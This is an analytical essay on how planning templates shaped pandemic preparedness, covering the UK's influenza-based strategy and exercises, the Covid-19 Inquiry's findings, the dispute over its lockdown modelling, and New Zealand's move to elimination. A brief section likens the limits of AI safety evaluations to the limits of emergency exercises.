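# Choosing the Wrong Template When Preparing for New Kinds of AI Failure

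## What a planning template is

Emergency planning means deciding, before an emergency, who will act, with what supplies and under what legal powers. Planners rarely know which emergency will come, so they work from an example, either a past event or one they have imagined in some detail. The example becomes a template when they take its features for granted in the plan. In 2020 several governments responded to a coronavirus with plans they had written for influenza, and official inquiries have since documented in detail where the assumptions borrowed from influenza failed. People who prepare for failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also need examples, and they take many from nuclear technology, biology and security.

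The United Kingdom's 2019 risk assessment contained two very different templates for a new disease. Its influenza entry, made public later as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), put deaths from a severe pandemic at 820,000. It also included milder and worse influenza pandemics, with 65,600, 328,000 and 3.28 million deaths. The entry for any other emerging infection, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), put deaths at 200. The assessment had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza reached the scale of a pandemic. Covid-19 was such a disease, and the Inquiry's first report, Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), put the UK deaths involving it at over 225,000 by June 2023.

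Both figures come from what the UK government calls a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the most severe plausible version of a risk. Officials use it to decide how much to prepare and do not mean it as a forecast. Planners derive planning assumptions from a scenario. These are specific statements about the threat or the response that must hold for the plan to work, for example that half the population will fall ill. When a scenario is based on a past event, the planners are reasoning by analogy. The familiar case is called the source case, and the new case is called the target case.

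A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong, and it is novel if no existing plan covers it. It can be novel even if experts expected it. Jimmy Whitworth, who advised the Inquiry on disease surveillance, called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020, yet no UK plan covered one.

### From scenario to plan

A template enters a plan when planners choose a scenario, draw assumptions from it, match stockpiles and powers to those assumptions, and then rehearse the same scenario in exercises.

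UK officials based their influenza scenario on the 1918 pandemic. They counted four influenza pandemics in a hundred years, one of them about as lethal as their scenario, and estimated a likelihood of 1–2% a year. Choosing which past cases to count is itself a problem, known as the reference class problem. For emerging infections, the source case changed over time. In 2014, officials used the 2002 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease (Department of Health, *Emerging infectious diseases*, 2024). The department's *Risk assessment template* (2018) instead used the 2015 South Korean outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, in which one returning traveller set off 186 cases and 38 deaths, largely inside hospitals.

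The 2019 entry for the emerging-disease scenario drew on two outbreaks, although Hallett concluded that SARS was its sole basis. Officials took their lower bound for the death toll from an outbreak in South Korea, and cited the roughly 350 SARS deaths in China as a sign that the toll could be higher. The difference matters little for the plan, since health authorities had contained both outbreaks well short of a pandemic.

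Officials warned in the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) that choosing one scenario to represent a group of risks can hide the group's total risk. For example, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth may be unlikely, but an outbreak of at least one exotic animal disease is much more likely. The same reasoning applies to human disease. But planning for many scenarios takes more work, and Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

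The second step is mostly arithmetic. Officials assumed that half of a population of 65.6 million would fall ill, or 32.8 million people. They assumed a case fatality ratio (the share of people with symptoms who die) of 2.5%, which gives 820,000 deaths. They also assumed that 4% of the sick, or 1,312,000 people, would need hospital care, and that a quarter of those would need the highest level of critical care. Assumptions can also carry over from one scenario to another. For the mildest influenza variation, officials lowered the share falling ill to 32.5% and the fatality ratio to 0.2%, which would give about 43,000 deaths. They instead gave 65,600, which fits only if half the population falls ill, as in the main scenario.

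Some of the assumptions concerned the response. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus, so the toll of 820,000 assumes no countermeasures. For the MERS-like outbreak, by contrast, they assumed that infection control around identified cases would mostly limit the disease to close contacts, health workers and patients. They expressed low confidence in their estimate of that scenario's likelihood, and noted that an airborne disease might achieve sustained spread from person to person.

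The Cabinet Office then merged the scenarios into national planning assumptions by taking the worst figure from any scenario for each type of consequence. For excess deaths, that was influenza's 820,000, far above the 3,000 for severe cold or the 2,000 for a heatwave, and the Cabinet Office named influenza the "driver" of the assumption. A local planner who wanted to know how many deaths to prepare for therefore received influenza's number, along with waves of around 15 weeks each.

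There is a good case for planning from assumptions. In *Preparing for uncertainty during public health emergencies*, Tam (2020), writing as Canada's chief public health officer, described assumptions as a starting point that lets responders act quickly and helps them see which data to collect. Her example was the assumption that a new influenza virus will spread between people as seasonal influenza does. Hospital staff then know which precautions to start with, and can scale them up or down if the virus behaves differently. On this account, a wrong assumption does limited harm as long as somebody checks it and can change course.

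The third step determines whether the means exist. For influenza, officials listed surge plans for hospitals, management of excess deaths, cover for absent workers and stockpiles. They listed contact tracing (finding the people whom a patient may have infected) and quarantine facilities under emerging disease, where the scenario had 2,000 casualties. England's specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds in total. The UK's plans thus included the functions that governments wanted most in early 2020, but at a size suited to a hospital outbreak.

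The UK government had intended its stockpiles of protective equipment for influenza, according to *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. Together with a smaller reserve for leaving the European Union, they held two weeks' supply or less of most types of equipment that health and social care needed. The influenza stockpile contained no gowns. By the National Audit Office's count, government procured 32 billion items between February and July 2020, 80 times the 400 million in the influenza stockpile that January. The shortages had causes besides the influenza template, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) lists inadequate planning as one of several causes of delay. Officials used the same template for legal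 powers, and their 2017 work plan included a draft influenza pandemic bill.

Exercises are the last step in the sequence. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 participants and simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Exercise Alice, eight months earlier, began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Each rehearsed one of the two existing scenarios at roughly the scale that scenario assumed. Cygnus showed that the UK could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, so an exercise that stays within a template can still find serious faults. But neither exercise required anyone to test or trace contacts on a mass scale, and Hallett found no UK exercise before 2020 that did.

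*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, notes that many countries besides the UK centred their exercises on influenza. It raises the possibility, for further research, that these exercises framed what officials expected. This is plausible, but a list of exercises cannot show what the participants later had in mind.

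### The epidemiology behind the assumptions

Influenza and coronavirus plans differ mainly because of how fast the diseases spread and when infected people become infectious. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R depends on both the virus and the population. It falls as people become immune or meet fewer others.

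Speed also depends on the interval between successive cases, usually measured from one person's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone they infect. If the interval is T days, one case leads after t days to a round of about R^(t/T) new cases. If R is 2, that round after 30 days is 2^10, or 1,024, new cases with a three-day interval, but only 2^5, or 32, with a six-day interval. A longer interval also gives contact tracers more time to reach people before they infect others. Influenza's short interval makes tracing difficult.

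Isolating the sick is less effective when people spread a disease before they have symptoms. Suppose R is 3 and 40% of infections happen before the infecting person feels ill. Even if every patient went into perfect isolation at the first symptom, R would still be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the epidemic would keep growing. Isolation at first symptoms can stop an epidemic by itself only if the share of infections that happen earlier is below 1/R. Infection without symptoms was not widespread in SARS, and health authorities controlled it with contact tracing, quarantine and isolation, without a vaccine. It was widespread in Covid-19, as it had been in past influenza pandemics. Influenza was therefore the closer source case on this point, even though the virus that causes Covid-19 is more closely related to the SARS virus.

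Governments can aim at different values of R. Mitigation slows an epidemic and lowers its peak, so hospitals receive their patients over a longer period, but it accepts that much of the population will be infected. R stays above 1 until enough people are immune. In the simplest model, the share needed is 1 − 1/R, where R is the starting value, so half the population if R began at 2. Suppression pushes R below 1 so that cases fall, without aiming for zero, and cases can rise again when the measures end. Elimination reduces transmission within a country to zero and keeps new cases out, so it needs border controls for as long as the disease circulates elsewhere. Hallett points out that experts do not widely agree on clear definitions of mitigation and suppression, and some disputes about what a government intended in 2020 are partly about these words.

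### Wrong event, wrong scale, wrong doctrine

A template can fail because planners prepared for the wrong event, as when they expect influenza and a coronavirus arrives. The harm depends on whether the two differ in something the plan relies on. A plan for excess deaths works much the same for either virus, but a stock of influenza antivirals does not. UK officials have since somewhat widened the range of pathogens they consider. The *Health security risk assessment* (2025) ranks both influenza and novel coronaviruses among the greatest risks. The Cabinet Office still bases its main pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, but now adds variations for other pathogens.

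Planners may also prepare for the right kind of event at the wrong scale. The UK's emerging-disease scenario came close to Covid-19. It described an airborne coronavirus that had no vaccine and arrived from abroad before anyone had identified it, but its numbers were too low by a factor of a thousand. Multiplying the supplies does not always correct such an error, because some methods stop working as cases increase. A local health team can telephone the contacts of a few patients, but tracing the contacts of a hundred thousand patients requires laboratories, software and a workforce that somebody has to organise beforehand.

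The remaining error is in doctrine, meaning what planners believe a response can achieve. Planners may describe the pathogen and its scale correctly but still prepare badly if they assume that nobody can stop it and plan only to treat the sick and bury the dead. Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that this error was "significantly bigger" than the choice of influenza. He had been responsible for the plan for a year and a half before the pandemic, and had reason to blame a doctrine he inherited. Planners can also be too optimistic about what a response can achieve, as in the MERS-like scenario, where officials relied on infection control to contain the outbreak.

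All of these errors were present in the UK in 2020, so it is hard to tell how much harm each one did. Comparing the influenza scenario's 820,000 deaths with the 225,000 that followed does not help, because officials left countermeasures out of the first figure, while the second reflects lockdowns and vaccination. A better comparison is with countries that started from a similar influenza plan and then changed their doctrine.

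### AI agents and safety evaluations

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and networks. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, often for hours and without a person approving each step. Its failures can therefore include actions, such as deleting files or entering a computer system without permission, as well as wrong answers.

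In a safety evaluation, developers or outside testers give an AI system tasks under controlled conditions to learn whether it can do something dangerous, and whether it tends to do so unasked. The testers have to choose the tasks in advance, and they make assumptions about the setting, for example that the agent cannot reach the open internet. Like an emergency exercise, an evaluation can expose a weakness that appears in the chosen scenario, but a good result is weak evidence about failure modes the testers did not think to include.

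## The United Kingdom's influenza strategy and its abandonment in 2020

When Covid-19 arrived, the UK's only pandemic strategy was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and could have written separate strategies, but all three adopted this one.

Officials wrote the Strategy after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was caused by a new influenza virus and turned out mild. Dame Deirdre Hine led an independent review of the UK's response and judged it proportionate and effective. She also thought that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner, and that resources would then have gone to treating patients instead of containing the disease. Her main recommendation was that ministers should decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response in proportion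 to the risk.

Officials wrote much of the Strategy in response to that review. They wanted plans that would suit a mild virus as well as the worst case. They stopped using the World Health Organization's alert phases as triggers, because the UK was already well into its first wave when the organisation declared a pandemic. They replaced them with their own phases, called detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. According to *First post-2009 national pandemic plan published in Europe* (2011), a notice from the European Union's disease control agency, the ECDC, the draft may have been the first national plan in Europe to use the lessons of 2009. UK officials also warned that it would be dangerous to treat swine flu as typical.

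Hallett found serious faults in the Strategy but praised its objectives, which required ministers to weigh harm to health against harm to society and the economy. She was less impressed by the table in which officials matched responses to pandemics of low, moderate and high impact. For high-impact pandemics, they wrote that hospitals could provide only emergency services, which describes an expected effect without specifying what planners should do about it.

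### How many deaths the plan allowed for

The Strategy already contained the two rates behind the 2019 influenza scenario. Up to half the population could fall ill, and up to 2.5% of those who fell ill could die if no treatment worked. Hallett applied these rates to the 2020 population of about 67 million and got 837,500 deaths (67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025).

That total is her calculation, and the Strategy did not ask local services to plan for anything so large. The Department of Health told local planners to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks. At the upper figure, that would be 7,500 deaths a day over those three weeks. Officials chose a lower number because a virus that was both very widespread and very lethal seemed improbable, and because they considered what local services could practicably do. If half of 67 million people fell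 ill, 315,000 deaths would correspond to a case fatality ratio of about 0.9%. By 2019 planners also had a second official total, the 820,000 deaths in the Cabinet Office's planning assumptions.

Hallett concluded that calling the UK well prepared before 2020 meant that it should have been able to manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them. But officials did plan to reduce the number of deaths by giving antivirals and antibiotics, asking sick people to stay at home, and vaccinating people once a vaccine existed, probably after four to six months. These are forms of mitigation, so Hallett overstates her case when she writes that the Strategy did not consider mitigation. She is right that it did not consider suppression, which appears nowhere in the document.

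### What the assumptions left unbuilt

The strategy's most far-reaching assumption was that nobody could stop the virus from spreading. The Department of Health reasoned that influenza's short incubation period, usually two to three days, would allow cases to appear around the world before a vaccine was available. It cited modelling in which a 90% cut in air travel to the UK delayed the peak by only one to two weeks, and a 99.9% cut by perhaps two months. Officials concluded that trying to halt a new pandemic virus would be "a waste of public health resources".

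The plans did include testing and contact tracing, but only in the opening phases, to learn about the virus and slow the first local outbreaks. Once cases appeared with no link to any known case, the plans called for a shift from tracing to treatment, at about the time when tracing would have had to expand.

So nobody built a testing and contact tracing system that could be scaled up. Duncan Selbie ran Public Health England, then the country's public health agency, from 2012 to 2020. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the agency had taken no steps to expand laboratory capacity for a surge and had never planned to do mass testing or mass contact tracing. It considered a few hundred cases large scale. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said that the agency refused to use private laboratories. At a meeting in January 2017, its representatives had said that using them was unlikely but had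 not ruled it out. Hallett found no scalable system in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland either. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, had advised that the UK needed local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, and had cautioned against relying on mathematical models in their place.

The same assumption shaped border policy. The government had no plans to close the borders, and officials saw no benefit in screening arrivals. When Public Health England reviewed its services at ports in 2017, it found no document describing how the agencies there should work together. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports, but it was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. The case against travel restrictions was reasonable for influenza,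 since a delay of two months achieves little if a vaccine is at least four months away. Such a delay helps a country more if it uses the time to build laboratories and train contact tracers, but officials had already decided that those efforts would fail.

The strategy also assumed that healthy people would carry on as normal. Officials presumed the government would not restrict public gatherings or transport. They had found very limited evidence that cancelling events reduces influenza transmission, and they thought crowds might help morale as a sign of normal life. Schools would generally stay open once the virus was established. Closing them was possible in a very high-impact pandemic, but the department advised schools not to make closure the main focus of their planning.

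The economic planning had the same limits. To illustrate the possible loss, officials supposed that half of all employees would miss about 3.5% of a working year through illness. With a national income of £1.6 trillion, the loss would be £28 billion (£1.6 trillion × 0.5 × 0.035). Hallett cites an estimate that government spending on Covid-19 will exceed £376 billion. Lost output and public spending are different quantities, but most of the gap comes from the cost of the response, which the illustration left out. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that neither the UK Treasury nor, as far as he knew, any other western treasury had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. He said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it.

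Officials also assumed that compliance would be voluntary. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed in 2017. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 did allow ministers to make regulations against a serious and imminent threat, and the Strategy gave SARS as an example of one. But they had not worked out in advance which activities to prohibit, on what evidence or for how long. In September 2016 the health department's board recognised that quarantining thousands of people would raise significant issues. By then the department had paused a study of how East Asian countries did it, and it had not resumed the study by 2020. Hallett accepts that a lockdown, meaning a legal order to stay at home, should be a last resort, but she argues that a government that might use one should think it through beforehand.

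### A gap between two templates

The UK's other template, the scenario for emerging infections, had a similar weakness. It was based on advice from an expert committee in February 2013, which thought another outbreak of an emerging respiratory disease was likely but said nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The health department still needed a number, so it based the scenario's scale on SARS, which had caused one confirmed case and no deaths in the UK.

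UK risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly cited a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked the government for this plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written, one for SARS in 2003 and one for MERS in 2014. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. Real preparations began during the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, when NHS England set up a programme for high consequence infectious diseases. These diseases typically kill a large share of patients, may be hard to recognise quickly and may have no effective treatment. The programme was for small numbers of patients. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the programme ran in parallel with the influenza strategy.

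Covid-19 fit neither of the two plans. For influenza, officials expected millions of cases and had given up on containment. For a disease like SARS, they relied on containment, but the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 never allowed for more than 10,000 casualties. Covid-19 required containment at the scale of the influenza plan, and no official was responsible for that combination. Hallett argues that if the department had considered the two kinds of disease together, its routine testing, tracing and isolation for dangerous infections would have been ready to expand. This is probably too hopeful, because combining the plans would not have funded the necessary laboratories, though it would at least have shown planners that they were missing.

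### What Cygnus and Alice found

Exercise Cygnus, the influenza exercise of October 2016, produced 22 detailed lessons. Participants found that the NHS, social care and the services that handle deaths could not expand enough for a severe pandemic. The NHS proposed freeing beds by moving patients into care homes, which raised the question of how much support the homes would need. Many participants relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans, although the Strategy had warned against treating it as typical.

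Ministers on a National Security Council committee discussed the results in February 2017. They agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, to describe several possible kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. In doing so, they briefly questioned the doctrine that spread was unstoppable. In March, officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department formed a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work. Its plan covered hospital triage, social care, excess deaths, workforce absence and a draft bill. Hallett found that it omitted all three of the ministers' ideas, which would have changed the doctrine.

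The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, the government had still not completed 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay, since the board had been due to finish by 2018 and was already late.

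Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak, came closer to what the UK would need in 2020. Participants asked about South Korea, where the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and discussed using hotels for isolation. They set out 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing for the MERS virus, a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. Wormald told the Inquiry that officials had partly completed some of them, but they never produced the South Korean paper or the work on quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

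Completing every action from Alice would not have given the UK mass testing, because the scenario had only 50 confirmed cases. But it would have shown planners a recent example of mass quarantine, which their own plans did not include. The department took a similar view in September 2020, writing that a fuller understanding of the Asian responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

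### January to March 2020

When the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board next met, on 23 January 2020, a new coronavirus was already spreading in China. Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, calls February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers in all four nations had become aware that China had far more serious cases than it was officially reporting, and that the virus had left the country. The four governments knew that up to 80% of the population might become infected in the reasonable worst case. It was also becoming clear that testing and tracing were inadequate for a pandemic. Yet the governments did not speed up, partly, Hallett says, because they relied on misleading assurances about how well the UK had prepared. The influenza template therefore did harm by giving ministers a reason to feel safe, apart from any effect it had on stockpiles.

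On 16 March the UK government advised people to isolate if ill, to quarantine with their households and to keep their distance from others, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). This advice still fitted the presumption of voluntary compliance, though it asked healthy people to change how they lived. The stay-at-home order of 23 March went against all three assumptions because it was compulsory, applied to healthy people and aimed to reverse the spread. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told the Inquiry that models did not play a big part in the move to lockdown, as Simmons reported in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown’s dodgy models*.

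Hancock told the Inquiry that the government dropped the Strategy because it was "woefully inadequate". Ministers did not try to adapt it, and they had nothing to put in its place. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described the lockdown as an improvised measure, with no guidelines for when to impose it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. None of the four governments had a strategy for ending it. Public health law let them act quickly, but Hallett found that using it fragmented decisions between the nations, and that the rules were often too complex to enforce easily. The message to stay at home was simple enough to work, but it also discouraged some people from seeking medical help they needed.

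It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the template. Hallett found that the governments were late again in the autumn of 2020, when scientists understood the virus much better and testing had improved. Nobody was following the influenza strategy by then. Some of the delay in March probably had the same causes as the delay in September, and a better plan would not have removed them.

### The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths

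The best-known number from the Inquiry's second report is its estimate that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from a model that Knock and colleagues built at Imperial College London. Neil Ferguson, also of Imperial, gave evidence on the model. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual deaths. These figures imply about 48,000 actual deaths, and about 25,000 with the earlier lockdown.

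The Imperial researchers' model divided the population by age and stage of infection, with further compartments for the stages of hospital care. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions and test results from seven English regions, which let them estimate what would have happened if the measures had come a week sooner. In a simpler case where infections double every seven days, starting the same measures seven days earlier halves the size of the epidemic when they take effect, and halves every later count of cases and deaths.

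In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote that the word "established" in the Inquiry's summary overstated the certainty of a modelled figure. His office had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown, so 23,000 is not an estimate of the effect of the legal order alone.

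In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" had been too definitive, and that the full report used more careful language. He added that the paper behind the figure had not made clear the role of the voluntary measures. The Inquiry stood by its finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the epidemiologists Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complained more sharply that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

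Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, disputes the model itself. The Imperial team had concluded that only full lockdowns brought R below 1. Wood used a different method and estimated that infections were probably falling before each of England's three lockdowns, because of milder measures and people's own caution. He and Ernst Wit then reworked the Imperial model and reached the same conclusion about the first two. They argue that more detailed models need more assumptions, which become harder to check as they interact, and point out that even the simplest version of the Imperial model tracks 684 states in each region. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) also note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, 18 days after the first lockdown began. People who die of Covid-19 usually do so about three weeks or more after infection, so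 these dates are consistent with infections peaking before the lockdown.

If Wood is right, the legal order contributed less than the Imperial model implies. Starting earlier would still have saved lives, because infections would have begun to fall from a lower peak, whatever made them fall. Hallett herself thinks a lockdown might have been unnecessary if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. If advice and caution were enough to bring R below 1, the officials behind the 2011 Strategy were more accurate about voluntary compliance than the events of 23 March suggest, though they were still wrong to plan for healthy people carrying on as normal.

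### How well the defences hold up

Officials had long described the influenza plan as adaptable, using the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything", and Hallett allows that this might have been true in principle. Parts of the plan did suit another virus, such as the arrangements for staff absence, excess deaths and keeping essential services running. But officials had mostly designed it to adapt to the severity of an influenza, with a smaller response to a milder one. Their example of adapting it to another disease was an outbreak of SARS in health care settings. Ministers never tried to adapt the plan in 2020, so it is not proven that this would have failed. But however they adapted it, the plan would not have supplied the laboratories and contact tracers they needed within weeks.

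Katharine Hammond makes a stronger argument, that her Cabinet Office secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemics. The government had reassigned people from one civil emergency to another at least 32 times since 2009, and it did not finish the work on its single influenza scenario. The same few officials would have had to plan for any additional scenarios.

This does not excuse neglecting cheap work, such as the briefing paper on South Korea. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million in total to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a pandemic began. Suppose a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and preparation would reduce the £376 billion bill by a tenth. Spending up to £376 million a year would then be worthwhile. These inputs are guesses, and a good share of the bill may have been unavoidable,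 but the research budget would still look small even if this estimate were a hundred times too high. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, also told the Inquiry that some capabilities are useful against many diseases, so the choice was not between one detailed plan and dozens. The government withdrew the 2011 Strategy and replaced it in March 2026, according to its page *Responding to a UK flu pandemic*.

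The weakest of the defences was the claim, made to the Inquiry by several government departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect people and kill many of them. In 2018 the World Health Organization put both on its list of diseases in urgent need of research, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. Hallett concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable, but accepted that influenza was and remains the greater risk.

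A narrower version of this defence is more convincing. Experts across the western world had ranked influenza first, and a 2019 international index rated the UK among the best-prepared countries. Officials could foresee the disease much more easily than the response to it, since no western government had planned to keep a whole population at home. But scientists inside government had questioned the lack of attention to prevention. Sir Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the national risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them. He raised the point twice more in 2014.

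### Doctrine or virus

Some people with less to defend than Hancock partly support his claim that the doctrine was a bigger error than the choice of influenza. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the Inquiry that he "half" agreed. He thought the UK had not considered enough how to stop a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but that it was sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced the doctrine to the worst-case scenario, which described a largely unmitigated epidemic. Planners who start from hundreds of thousands of deaths and no countermeasures can easily come to treat those deaths as unavoidable.

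Correcting one error at a time helps to weigh the claim. If officials had planned for a coronavirus but still believed that its spread was unstoppable, they would have saved money on influenza antivirals and perhaps bought more suitable protective equipment. They would have had no reason to build mass testing or prepare for quarantine. If they had instead kept planning for influenza but tried to reduce its transmission as far as possible, they would have had to work out when to close schools, how to support people at home, and how many tests laboratories could process. Much of that work would have been useful in 2020. A severe influenza pandemic would have exposed the same weakness, since ministers who would not accept the projected deaths in March 2020 would hardly have accepted 820,000 from influenza.

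The two errors were linked, though. Officials believed that spread was unstoppable because they were thinking about influenza, which has a short incubation period and moves quickly around the world. When the same department planned for a disease like SARS, it assumed that infection control would work. Hancock is right that the doctrine did more than the choice of influenza to leave the UK without tests, tracers and quarantine, but that choice is a large part of why officials held the doctrine.

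## New Zealand's change from an influenza plan to elimination

In early 2020 New Zealand, like the UK, had a pandemic plan for influenza, with the 1918 pandemic as its source case. The Ministry of Health's *New Zealand Influenza Pandemic Plan* (2017) used a model in which 40% of the population fell ill within eight weeks and 2% of the sick died. In a population of 4,766,140, that meant about 38,000 deaths, including about 23,500 in the fourth week, compared with about 600 in a normal week. According to the foreword, agencies could apply the framework to any pandemic, whatever the virus. Further on, the ministry wrote only that the approach could reasonably suit other respiratory diseases such as SARS.

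The plan had six phases. The first, Plan For It, was preparation. Keep It Out would begin once a new influenza virus was spreading steadily between people in at least two other countries. Officials would then use border controls to prevent or delay its arrival. Stamp It Out would begin with the first case in New Zealand, and health workers would try to control or eliminate each cluster. When clusters appeared in several places or got out of control, the country would move to Manage It and concentrate on reducing the harm. The last two phases covered the decline of the epidemic and recovery.

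This was more ambitious than the UK's strategy, since officials at least intended to use the border. But they expected containment to fail, and they listed triggers for moving forward through the phases but none for returning from Manage It to Stamp It Out. Amanda Kvalsvig and Michael Baker, epidemiologists at the University of Otago, argue that officials had assumed the virus would be unstoppable and a vaccine would be available. The plan therefore "ruled out adoption of an elimination strategy without explicitly saying so", as quoted in Research Professional News' *Paper calls for public inquiry to inform planning for future crises*.

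The Office of the Auditor-General's *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response to the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020* (2022) concluded that the influenza plan had "limited applicability". Many of the officials interviewed had found it hard to engage with and short of guidance on how to carry it out. The ministry had not substantively updated the plan since 2010. It had run a pandemic exercise in 2017/18, but officials learned at a meeting in January 2020 that agencies had not fully implemented the recommendations. The board of senior officials responsible for overseeing pandemic risk did not meet in the first half of 2019 or the first half of 2020. Other interviewees thought the plan was a good start, and early public health advice called it a "sound framework" that needed adapting to a coronavirus. The auditors did not examine policy decisions such as closing the border, so they mostly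 assessed whether people could use the plan and said little about its doctrine.

### The evidence from China

At first the government followed the plan. By the end of January 2020 the health ministry had set up a public health response at the border and told local units to start planning for contact tracing. On 3 February the government restricted entry for travellers from China. When New Zealand confirmed its first case on 28 February, the committee of chief executives advising the government noted that the country had to prepare for the plan's Manage It phase while still trying to keep the virus out and stamp it out. Officials still expected to go through the influenza phases in order.

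Some public health researchers had already considered a different source case. Early in the outbreak, they reasoned in a Public Health Communication Centre blog post that basic public health measures could control the new virus if it behaved like SARS, though nobody yet knew whether it would. Better evidence came when China's daily count of new cases fell from over 3,000 in early February to 119 within weeks. An article from the University of Otago urged New Zealanders to learn from this decline. China had reversed a large epidemic without a vaccine, which New Zealand's influenza planners had not thought possible.

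The WHO-China Joint Mission (2020), a group of Chinese and international experts, then offered an explanation. It wrote in its slides that Covid-19 was neither SARS nor influenza, and put the interval between successive cases at four to five days, compared with one to two for influenza. Kvalsvig and Baker later called the insight that Covid-19 was neither disease "transformative" for New Zealand's response. They had argued for the change in strategy themselves, but the auditors' timeline also places it in the weeks after this evidence appeared.

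Those extra days help contact tracers. Suppose a patient gets tested a day after symptoms begin, the laboratory takes another day, and tracers reach the patient's contacts on the third day. With influenza, many of the infected contacts are already ill by then and have started infecting others. With the new coronavirus, a typical infected contact would not fall ill until the fourth or fifth day, so tracers could quarantine that person before then. Because Covid-19 also spreads before symptoms, tracers still have to work fast and quarantine contacts who feel well.

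In another respect the coronavirus was harder to stop. *The End of the Elimination Strategy*, a study of New Zealand's later change of strategy, gives a reproduction number (R) of 1.5 for influenza and 2.4 for the original strain of the coronavirus. To make cases fall, a country has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections, which is a third for influenza but 58% for the coronavirus. Contact tracers were unlikely to manage that alone once the virus was spreading. The case for elimination depended on a lockdown to cut cases to a number the tracers could handle, and on border controls to keep them there.

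### From phases to alert levels

Baker and his colleagues developed this case in February and March. They published it in a medical journal on 3 April, when the country was already in lockdown, as *New Zealand's elimination strategy for the COVID-19 pandemic* (Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, 2020). The weakness of the health system supported their argument. New Zealand had little capacity for contact tracing, and fewer than a third as many intensive care beds per person as the average of 22 wealthy countries. Government modelling in March showed that hospitals would not cope if the virus spread in the community. Advisers also wanted to protect Māori, who had died at five to seven times the rate of other New Zealanders in the 1918 pandemic, on which officials had based their mitigation plan.

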